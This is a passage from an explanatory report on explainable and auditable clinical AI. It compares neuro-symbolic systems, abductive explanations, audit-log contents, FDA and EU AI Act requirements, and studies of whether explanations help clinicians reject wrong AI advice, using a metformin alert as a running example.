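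They also compared the full system with general vision-language models. The best of these, GPT-4o, scored 67.4% on the colorectal images. The comparison favours their system because their system had trained on images from the same collection and GPT-4o hadn't.

Cao and colleagues rate the auditability of the full system as "Full" and of its image classifier as "None", but most of the accuracy comes from the classifier. On GADVR, the SQL branch diagnosed 45.0% of the images correctly and the full system 83.5%. If the branch performs equally well inside the full system, then for at least 38.5% of the images the final diagnosis was correct but the SQL branch favoured a different one. For these images, the query results record an argument that the final agent rejected, so they can't explain the diagnosis.

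In an example where the queries did help, the classifier mistook a tubular tumour for a papillary one, but the measurements fitted the tubular type and the system gave the correct diagnosis. Cao and colleagues suggest flagging images for review when the two branches disagree. But the accuracy figures imply that the branches disagree on at least 33% of GADVR images, so pathologists would have many images to review.

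### NEURON

A neuro-symbolic system combines neural networks or other learned models with explicit symbols, but it doesn't necessarily produce a derivation. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) combines a medical ontology, a predictive model and a language model to estimate whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. An ontology is an organised set of concepts and the relations between them. NEURON uses SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary arranged in a hierarchy, where a specific condition "is a" case of a more general one.

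A rule engine could use these links to derive that a patient with acute heart failure has heart failure. NEURON instead gives each term a list of numbers that reflects its place in the hierarchy, and combines the lists for a patient's terms into one list of 32 numbers. It also counts how many of the patient's terms fall into broader categories. The predictive model receives this list and the counts, along with 18 clinical variables such as age, blood pressure and urine output.

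The data came from 13,659 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the hospital database behind many of the attention experiments. The patient died in 2,103 of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried four kinds of predictive model:

| Model | AUROC, clinical variables only | AUROC, with ontology |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.76 |
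| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The improvement was consistent but modest. At the study's cutoff, XGBoost with the ontology identified only 18% of the patients who died, compared with 20% without it. Some of the improvement may depend on information that wouldn't be available when the prediction is needed. The clinical variables come from the first day in intensive care, but hospitals usually finalise diagnosis codes after discharge. If the SNOMED terms come from those codes, they could include complications that developed after the first day.

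To explain a prediction, NEURON first calculates SHAP scores for the input variables. A language model then writes a narrative from the highest-scoring variables, the patient's values, the SNOMED terms, a table of clinical thresholds and the clinical notes. In the published example, the narrative attributes the patient's raised risk to signs of poor kidney function and low blood oxygen, and recommends closer monitoring.

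This narrative mixes explanations of the prediction with explanations of the patient's illness. The predictive model never receives the notes, so anything the narrative takes from them may explain why the patient is ill but can't explain the prediction. The instructions to the language model also forbid it to mention SHAP or the model's internal mechanics, which makes it harder for a doctor to tell the two kinds of explanation apart. The 32 ontology numbers have no individual clinical meaning, so NEURON combines them into a single factor. The ontology therefore improves the prediction partly through numbers that the narrative can't explain.

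Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP scores. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Quality | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Another language model, not clinicians, gave these ratings. The narratives scored much higher overall but barely higher on faithfulness. The researchers repeated the evaluation 30 times on the same patient's data, so the averages don't show how well the narratives work for other patients.

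In a separate check, the narrative correctly gave the name, value and direction of effect for about 72% of the important variables it was required to cover. The language model also added information that none of the five sources contained, despite instructions not to. In some runs, a smaller model stated that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the record showed the patient was receiving neither. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP, not in place of it, and plan to evaluate them with clinicians.

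### Explanations with a proof

Logic can provide post-hoc explanations that are provably correct, whereas NEURON's post-hoc narratives have no guarantee of accuracy. A formal abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the model's output and includes no unnecessary values. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses such explanations to compare the reasons behind a model's diagnoses with clinicians' reasons.

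If f is the model and x is the patient's input, a set S of values from x is an abductive explanation when two conditions hold:

- f(x′) = f(x) for every possible input x′ that has the values in S.
- Removing any value from S makes the first condition false.

Suppose a small model decides whether to raise the metformin alert from three yes-or-no features: M, the patient takes metformin; E, the eGFR is below 30; and K, the letter comes from the kidney clinic. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The model computes

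score = 2M + E + K

and raises the alert if the score is at least 3. Without metformin the score can't exceed 2, so there is never an alert. With metformin, there are four possibilities:

| eGFR below 30 | Kidney clinic letterhead | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 3 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| No | No | 2 | No |

Our patient has all three features. To find an explanation, a solver starts with all three values and tries to release them one at a time:

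1. Release the letterhead, so that K can be 0 or 1. With M and E still fixed at 1, the score is at least 3. The alert is certain, so the letterhead is unnecessary.
2. Release the eGFR too. With only M fixed, the score can fall to 2. The alert is no longer certain, so the eGFR has to stay.
3. Release metformin instead. With only E fixed, the score can fall to 1, so metformin has to stay as well.

The explanation is therefore "takes metformin and has an eGFR below 30", which is medically sensible. But if the solver starts by releasing the eGFR, it finds a different explanation, which is "takes metformin and has a letter from the kidney clinic". This explanation is equally correct, and it proves that the model would raise the alert for any metformin patient with that letterhead, even one with healthy kidneys.

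One abductive explanation can therefore be true and still leave out a serious fault. An auditor can use the solver to list every such explanation, or to check whether the model can reach the alert without relying on the eGFR. Sonna and Grastien use the second kind of check in their audit.

An abductive explanation is post-hoc because the solver computes it after the model has given its output, but it is exact. Rudin's objection that an explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to a simpler model that imitates the original. An abductive explanation makes a narrower statement about the original model, and the solver proves it for every input the statement covers.

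However, the proof shows only that certain values are sufficient for the output, not how the model calculated it. In the example, both explanations hold for the same patient, and neither is the one true reason. The proof also doesn't show that the output is medically correct.

Solvers normally consider every combination of values, including ones that no patient could have. This can make explanations longer than necessary, because the solver has to keep a value in the explanation just to exclude an impossible patient. Developers can add background knowledge to rule out such cases, but the guarantee then covers only patients who fit that knowledge.

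### Testing diagnostic models for the right reasons

Sonna and Grastien tested three simple models, including a one-layer neural network, on breast tumours, heart disease and mental health treatment. For tumours and heart disease, they searched the training data for a combination of features that occurred only in positive cases. They reasoned that a clinician could diagnose such a case from this combination alone. They then used the solver to check whether the model had any explanation that left out the combination, and counted the model as misaligned with clinical reasoning if it did.

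All the models classified these cases correctly, but their reasons often differed. On the breast data, the best model was aligned in only about 14% of the 180 cases. On the heart data, misalignment ranged from under 6% to about 14% of 37 cases.

This criterion is strict because a model counts as misaligned if it has a second sufficient reason, even a good one. The metformin alert, for which either a low eGFR or a recorded acidosis is sufficient, would fail if the clinician's rule included only the eGFR. Sonna and Grastien therefore propose a milder criterion that requires at least one explanation to include the clinician's reason.

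The breast cancer results also need caution because the labels appear to be reversed. The paper treats 357 tumours as positive for cancer, but 357 is the number of benign tumours in this widely used dataset. The paper's sign of cancer, low values for both texture and indentations in the outline of the nuclei, would make more sense as a sign of a benign tumour. The explanations can still be correct about the models, but they would mislead a doctor who used them as evidence about cancer.

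For mental health, the models predicted whether people working in technology had sought treatment. In two of the models, being a US citizen was the feature that most often mattered for positive predictions, at 158 and 165 of 553 cases. An auditor would want to know that a feature other than a symptom mattered this often.

### The cost of a guarantee

Each time the solver releases a value, it has to prove something about every input that is still possible. Three yes-or-no features allow 8 inputs, but 30 allow more than a billion. Sonna and Grastien's models used at most 13 yes-or-no features, which allow at most 8,192 inputs, and a computer can try them all. Their results don't show that the method works for larger models.

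Solvers can avoid trying every input by reasoning about the model's structure, but this becomes difficult for large neural networks. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. The solver may have to consider both cases for each unit, which means up to 1,048,576 combinations for twenty units. Each further unit doubles the maximum.

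Tools such as Reluplex and Marabou use logical methods to reduce the work of verifying neural networks, and can prove safety properties of some networks, such as that an aircraft collision-avoidance system will always order a turn when another aircraft comes too close. But according to Guo and colleagues, verification grows exponentially harder with a network's depth and width, so it is impractical for large language models unless researchers greatly simplify them.

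A hospital might therefore get proven explanations for a small model that predicts risk from a few extracted facts, but it couldn't get them for the language model that extracts those facts from the notes.

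## What a clinician can check in each kind of record

A doctor who gets the metformin alert during an appointment may have only a minute to decide whether to act on it. How much the doctor can check in that time depends on what the screen shows.

### Three displays of the same alert

Suppose the alert comes in one of three forms:

- Highlighted note: the clinic note appears with "eGFR 27" and "metformin" shaded by attention weight.
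- Linked sentence: a language model has written "Stop metformin, because the eGFR of 27 is below 30". Clicking on the sentence opens the line of the clinic note that contains "eGFR 27".
- Rule chain: the five-line derivation appears, with a link from each fact to its source and from each rule to the paragraph of the drug label behind it.

| Can the doctor tell whether… | Highlighted note | Linked sentence | Rule chain |
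|---|---|---|---|
| 27 is the right value? | Only that the note contains it | Only that the note contains it | Yes, by opening the laboratory report |
| 27 is the latest value? | No | No | Yes, if the rule checks for later results |
| the label's rule applies? | Only from memory | Partly, because the sentence gives a limit but no source for it | Yes |
| the patient is an exception? | Only if the note mentions it | Only if the linked line mentions it | Only for exceptions in the rule base |
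| the eGFR caused the alert? | No | No | Yes |

The highlighted note and the linked sentence both lead to the clinic note, where someone may have mistyped the eGFR, so an accurate link can still lead to a wrong value. The rule chain is more reliable here only because the engine took the eGFR from the laboratory's own entry. If a language model had extracted it from the note, the chain would link to the note too.

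The chain can also show that the engine looked for a later result and found none. That search covers only the hospital's own database, so a doctor who knows the patient had a blood test elsewhere last week should still ask about it.

Exceptions are hard to check in all three displays. The creatinine behind the eGFR comes from muscle, so a very muscular patient can have a low eGFR despite healthy kidneys. Unless someone wrote a rule about this, the chain won't include it. But the chain lists every premise the engine used, so the doctor can see that muscle mass isn't among them. The shading and the linked sentence don't show what else the model took into account.

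The highlighted note's one advantage is that the doctor sees the whole note. If it also contains "stopped metformin in March because of nausea", the doctor may notice the sentence even if the network gave it no weight. The rule chain shows only the facts the engine used, and the link opens only the line the software chose. A hospital could get the benefits of both the chain and the full note by showing them side by side.

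### What the doctor can correct

If the patient did stop taking metformin in March, the doctor can mark line 1 of the rule chain as wrong and update the medication list. The engine then withdraws the alert, and other software that uses the list also gets the right information. If a rule is wrong, the doctor should report it to whoever maintains the rule base rather than change it, because the rule applies to every patient.

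The doctor can correct the highlighted note and run the network again. If the alert disappears, it depended on the text that changed. If the alert stays, there is no step to dispute, so the doctor can only dismiss it and send the case to the developer.

The doctor can rewrite or delete the linked sentence, but this doesn't change the language model, which may make the same mistake with the next patient.

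### A reviewer investigating harm

A reviewer investigating an injury has more time than the doctor had, but must work from what the hospital stored. Suppose a doctor dismissed the metformin alert and the patient developed lactic acidosis three months later. The reviewer also finds another patient who took metformin with an eGFR of 27 but never triggered an alert.

| Reviewer's question | Highlighted note | Linked sentence | Rule chain |
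|---|---|---|---|
| Was the alert right, given the information at the time? | Compare the saved note with the label then in force | Compare the saved note with the label then in force | Replay the rules then in force |
| Why did the alert appear? | Needs experiments on the saved model | Needs experiments on the saved model | Read the chain |
| Why did the other patient get no alert? | Needs experiments on the saved model | Needs experiments on the saved model | Replay the rules and find the premise that failed |
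| Which other patients might the fault affect? | Test the model on many notes | Test the model on many notes | Search for cases that used the same rule or source |
| How can the hospital fix the fault? | Retrain or replace the model, then test it again | Change the model or its instructions, then test it again | Correct the rule or fact, then rerun past cases |

The patient who got no alert is the harder case. Replaying the rules might trace the lack of an alert to a gap, such as the missing fact that Janumet contains metformin. For the neural network, the reviewer can recompute the attention weights but can't learn from them why the probability stayed below the alert threshold. The language model wrote no sentence for this patient, so there is no link to follow. The reviewer could ask the model why it didn't raise an alert, but its answer would be new text, not a record of the original run.

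All of these checks require the hospital to keep the inputs of runs that produced no alert, because a record of alerts alone leaves out the cases where an alert was missed.

None of the three displays shows why the doctor dismissed the alert. The doctor may have had a good reason, such as a newer blood test from another hospital, or may have closed the alert without reading it.

### What the audit file must contain

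To answer these questions, the hospital needs to have stored five things for each run, along with the output and the time:

1. The input data, exactly as the system received them. Someone may since have corrected the medication list, and a reviewer who looks only at today's list would conclude that the system ignored it.
2. The version of everything that affected the output. For a neural network, this means a copy of the model that still runs, because a version number is no use if the vendor has deleted the model. For a rule engine, it means the rule base, the engine, and any drug dictionary or language model that supplied facts.
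3. The settings. These include the probability at which the system raises an alert, the instructions to a language model, any element of chance in how it chooses words, and any filter that hides repeated alerts.
4. The record that the doctor saw, including the wording and which details the screen left folded away. A complete derivation in a database doesn't help a doctor whose screen showed only "Stop metformin".
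5. The doctor's response: who saw the alert, when, whether they accepted or dismissed it, and any reason they gave.

Settings such as the alert threshold are easy to overlook. In the worked example of attention, the network gave a probability of 0.77. If the hospital's threshold was 0.75 at the time and is now 0.80, a rerun would give the same probability but no alert, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the original alert was a malfunction.

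The doctor's response is the item most likely to be missing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* states that logs usually contain software events, such as inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. It argues that this isn't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The appliedAI Institute's guide for developers, *Record Keeping*, also recommends logging the changes that users make.

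### Why an exact copy of the weights doesn't settle the cause

A reviewer can open the stored attention weights, or rerun the network with the saved note, model and settings and get the same weights, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Either way, the reviewer knows exactly what the display looked like. But the cause of the alert depends on what would have happened if the note had been different, and rerunning the network on the same note doesn't test that.

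Suppose two networks process the metformin note, and consider just three positions: the clinic's letterhead, "eGFR" and "27". Both networks give these positions weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. In both, the output values of the three hidden states are 0, 0.5 and 2, so the total is

0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.5,

which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.82.

The hidden state at "27" has an output value of 2 in both networks, but Network A got it by mixing in the adjacent word "eGFR", while Network B mixed in the letterhead. Without the letterhead, Network B's output value at "27" would be −1. If the weights stayed the same, the network's total would fall to 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6.

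| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
| Probability for the original note | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Probability with the letterhead blanked out | 0.82 | 0.35 |

The saved displays are identical, and both show 70% of the weight on "27". But Network A responded to the kidney value and Network B to the name of the clinic. The reviewer can tell them apart only by running the model with the letterhead blanked out, which requires a working copy of the model.

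Replaying a rule chain also repeats a calculation, but the reviewer can see from the rules that removing the letterhead couldn't have changed the alert.

### The US criterion of independent review

In the US, what the doctor can check affects whether the FDA regulates the software at all. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

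1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

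*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA issued final guidance on these criteria in 2022. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the review criterion in ways other than those the FDA suggests.

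Software that fails a criterion counts as a medical device, so the FDA can require its developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. A hospital can still buy a system that no doctor could review independently, provided the developer has met the requirements for devices.

A good explanation also can't make up for failing another criterion. Software that analyses chest X-rays or tissue images is a device however clearly it shows its reasoning. The metformin system meets this criterion because a single laboratory result in a patient's record counts as medical information, not a signal.

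### What the FDA recommends showing

For the review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the input data it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values

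The FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. In one FDA example, software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease based on practice guidelines. The software meets the criterion because it identifies the guidelines, describes how the patient's data match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected data were missing.

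The metformin rule chain already shows most of this, but it would also need to report missing data. The developer would have to supply general information about purpose, users and validation, because a derivation for one patient doesn't include it.

One of the FDA's examples of failure that is relevant to the other displays is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails because the professional can't tell which data from the patient's record it considers, whether the training data resemble their own patients, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

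A developer might try to fill the last of these gaps with attention highlights. The FDA's recommendations for this criterion don't include a test of whether such highlights are faithful. But unfaithful highlights would lead the doctor to review the wrong basis for the output, so a developer who relies on them should be able to show that they mark the variables the model used.

In the other example, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails the standard because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings on the drugs' labels. By the same standard, a link to one line of the clinic note wouldn't be enough for the metformin alert. The doctor would also need the drug label that the recommendation is based on.

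The FDA also cautions against overloading the professional with information. It recommends putting what matters most to the decision first and making further detail available. A metformin alert could open with "eGFR 27 is below the label's limit of 30" and show the full proof chain on request.

### Urgent decisions and direct instructions

The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the criterion on independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It names alarms for stroke and sepsis as examples of devices, so a sepsis model like Rosnati and Fortuin's would remain a device if a hospital used it to raise alarms, however good its display. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance moved most of this concern about urgency from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review.

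The FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can make a doctor follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice appeared. For example, a doctor used to getting alerts may assume metformin is safe when none appears, even if a typing error has suppressed the alert.

The alert's wording also matters, because software that issues a specific treatment directive fails the criterion on recommendations, and "Stop metformin" sounds like one. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. It also lists warnings that a drug is unsuitable for a patient's disease among the functions that can qualify, and the metformin alert closely resembles one of its examples, an alert that a patient with asthma shouldn't get certain beta blockers.

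The FDA has not yet decided whether software that generates text needs different regulation. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no policy changes, and invited comments until 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the records of "high-risk" systems, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The 2028 date would apply to the metformin system if it is a medical device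 that must undergo an outside assessment.

Systems already on the market by then won't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The requirements for medical devices could also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases.

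The July amendments left the articles on logging, transparency and human oversight unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 12*, which covers logging, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release and during use. The required level of traceability depends on the system's purpose.

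Article 12 also lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. That list applies only to one category of biometric system, though *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents it as a general requirement. The Act doesn't list what a metformin system's log must contain, so the five items above go beyond its explicit wording.

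BAUER GROUP also says that organisations that use a system must keep its logs for at least six months. A family might not complain until a year after a patient was harmed, so a hospital that keeps logs only for this minimum period could have none left to audit.

*Article 13*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions for use. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies several points in the article where explanation techniques could help, including information relevant to explaining the output.

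According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The guide *EU AI Act Human Oversight* suggests evidence of this that a reviewer could look for, such as explanations tested with the people who will use them and overrides recorded in the log. For the metformin alert, that would mean testing the display with doctors and logging each dismissal.

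### Whether either law prefers one kind of record

Neither law requires a proof chain or rules out attention displays. The FDA applies the same review criterion to complex and simple software, whether or not the code is secret, and it accepts either machine learning or expert panels as the basis for a recommendation. The EU's amended Act lists symbolic AI and expert systems alongside machine learning and generative AI in its categories for assessing high-risk systems. A program with two hand-written rules might still be too simple to count as an AI system, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

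A rule chain makes it easier to meet the FDA's recommendations about the individual patient, because it shows how the patient's data match the criteria. A neural network's developer has to find another way to show this. The advantage is smaller under the EU's logging article, since a hospital could log a neural network's input, output and version just as well as a rule engine's, without recording any reason for the output.

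Under the EU AI Act, developers who train a model must meet quality criteria for their training, validation and testing data. For systems that involve no training, such as rule-based ones, the criteria cover only the testing data. A hospital that writes its metformin rules by hand would therefore have less to document about data, but if the system counts as high-risk, the hospital would still have to meet the same requirements for logging, transparency and oversight.

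## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A busy clinician may not read a record that could reveal an AI's error, or may read it and miss the error. To test whether explanations help, researchers would have to give clinicians wrong advice with and without an explanation and count how often they reject it. Few studies do this. Most ask clinicians which explanations they like, understand or trust.

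### What physicians wanted in 1980

Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, from the MYCIN project, reports one of the first surveys, in which 146 physicians answered questions about computer consultation systems. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

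The physicians ranked the ability to explain advice first among their demands, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second to last, at −0.45. They wanted explanations even though they expected errors. Ratings of the demands hardly differed between groups of physicians, which eases the concern that volunteers for a computing course might be unusually keen on computers.

Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and warn that doctors will probably reject dogmatic advice. This is sensible guidance for getting doctors to use a system, but a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes the error harder to notice.

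### Accuracy can rise while doctors catch fewer errors

Suppose a system raises 100 metformin alerts, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Adding an explanation makes the doctors more willing to follow all of them:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts followed, out of 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong alerts rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 85 |

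The doctors make more correct decisions with the explanation, but only because most alerts are right. They catch fewer of the wrong alerts. The explanation would look like a success in a study that measured only trust or overall accuracy.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and kept these outcomes apart. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome explicitly:

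| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last row concerns catching errors, and it has by far the fewest studies. The evidence is also weak overall. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51 studies, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

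The row on diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the studies compare an explained prediction with no AI. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues count the study as positive, but the prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the further 0.8 points from the heatmap were not statistically significant.

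### Preference and trust

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three types of explanation for a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The 39 nurses and physicians who completed the survey saw five cases, each with all three types:

- Feature scores showed how much each measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk.
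- Counterfactuals showed which changes to the measurements would bring the patient below the high-risk threshold.
- If-then rules listed conditions under which other changes would be unlikely to lower the prediction below that threshold.

Participants rated their agreement with several statements from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five most important measurements in each case, and could change the ranking after each explanation:

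| | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average number of ranking changes | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature scores did best on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize them. But the differences were small, and those in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant when participants rated the three types again at the end.

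The study also can't show whether higher trust was a good thing. Brown and colleagues chose patients whom the network rated as high-risk and altered some of the patients' values to raise the risk further. A clinician then confirmed that the cases were realistic and looked high-risk. Participants therefore never saw a plainly wrong warning and had no error to catch. They were not tested on incorrect predictions, where Brown and colleagues caution that explanations can lead to worse decisions.

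There is even less evidence about displays of attention weights. *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, 2026) describes a network that estimates risk for patients with rare diseases during rehabilitation. Twelve rehabilitation specialists rated 100 of its attention maps on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.01 for agreement with medical knowledge, 3.82 for clinical relevance, 3.54 for actionability and 2.31 for potential to mislead, where lower is better.

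These are moderately good ratings for plausibility. The specialists noted that some maps emphasised unexpected features without a clear clinical reason, but nobody told them which predictions were wrong or tested whether the maps helped them find the errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise caution and say the maps don't consistently have enough depth to change clinical reasoning substantially. Yet in their discussion they describe the same weights as a "transparent rationale" for the predictions, which these ratings can't establish.

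Clinicians' reports of their own understanding may also be unreliable. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose actual understanding of six kinds of AI output often differed from what they thought they had understood.

### A deliberately biased model

The best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong AI advice is an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, it included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

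Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were correct about 73% of the time. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-rays.

Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones rather than lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

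A standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps. Healthcare Dive reports that adding heatmaps to the biased models recovered 2.3 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but most of the loss remained.

This result is more troubling than the finding that attention can be unfaithful. The heatmap in the example was faithful enough to point to the irrelevant feature the model had used, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means. A highlighted collarbone shows which part of the image the model used, but the clinician has to work out that the model was relying on age.

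### How often people follow wrong advice

People also follow wrong advice that comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

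Other groups have resisted wrong advice better. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists classified images before and after seeing AI advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only 7%, and correct advice raised it by 3%. But *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. Their trust ratings alone would not have shown how often they accepted incorrect recommendations.

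Adding an explanation can increase this over-reliance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants, who were not specifically clinicians. Those who saw an explanation of each recommendation were more likely to accept it, including when it was wrong. Two of the six studies in the last row of Ud Din and colleagues' table are consistent with this. In one, clinicians followed 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew were wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the explanations grew more detailed.

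The two positive studies in that row used explanations designed to make clinicians think more carefully. One, frictional AI, makes advice harder to accept without thought. The other, which its developers call judicial, presents contrasting explanations, as a court hears opposing sides. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) also cites work in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the case deliberately. A metformin alert could prompt such a review by having the doctor confirm the date and source of the eGFR before accepting the advice. Doctors would probably tolerate that for a few important alerts but not for dozens a day.

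### Written explanations from a language model

The heatmap experiment predates most clinical use of language models, which can explain a diagnosis in sentences. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or its single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

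The step-by-step group did best. Its accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than that of the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists followed GPT-4 support a narrower conclusion:

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
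|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

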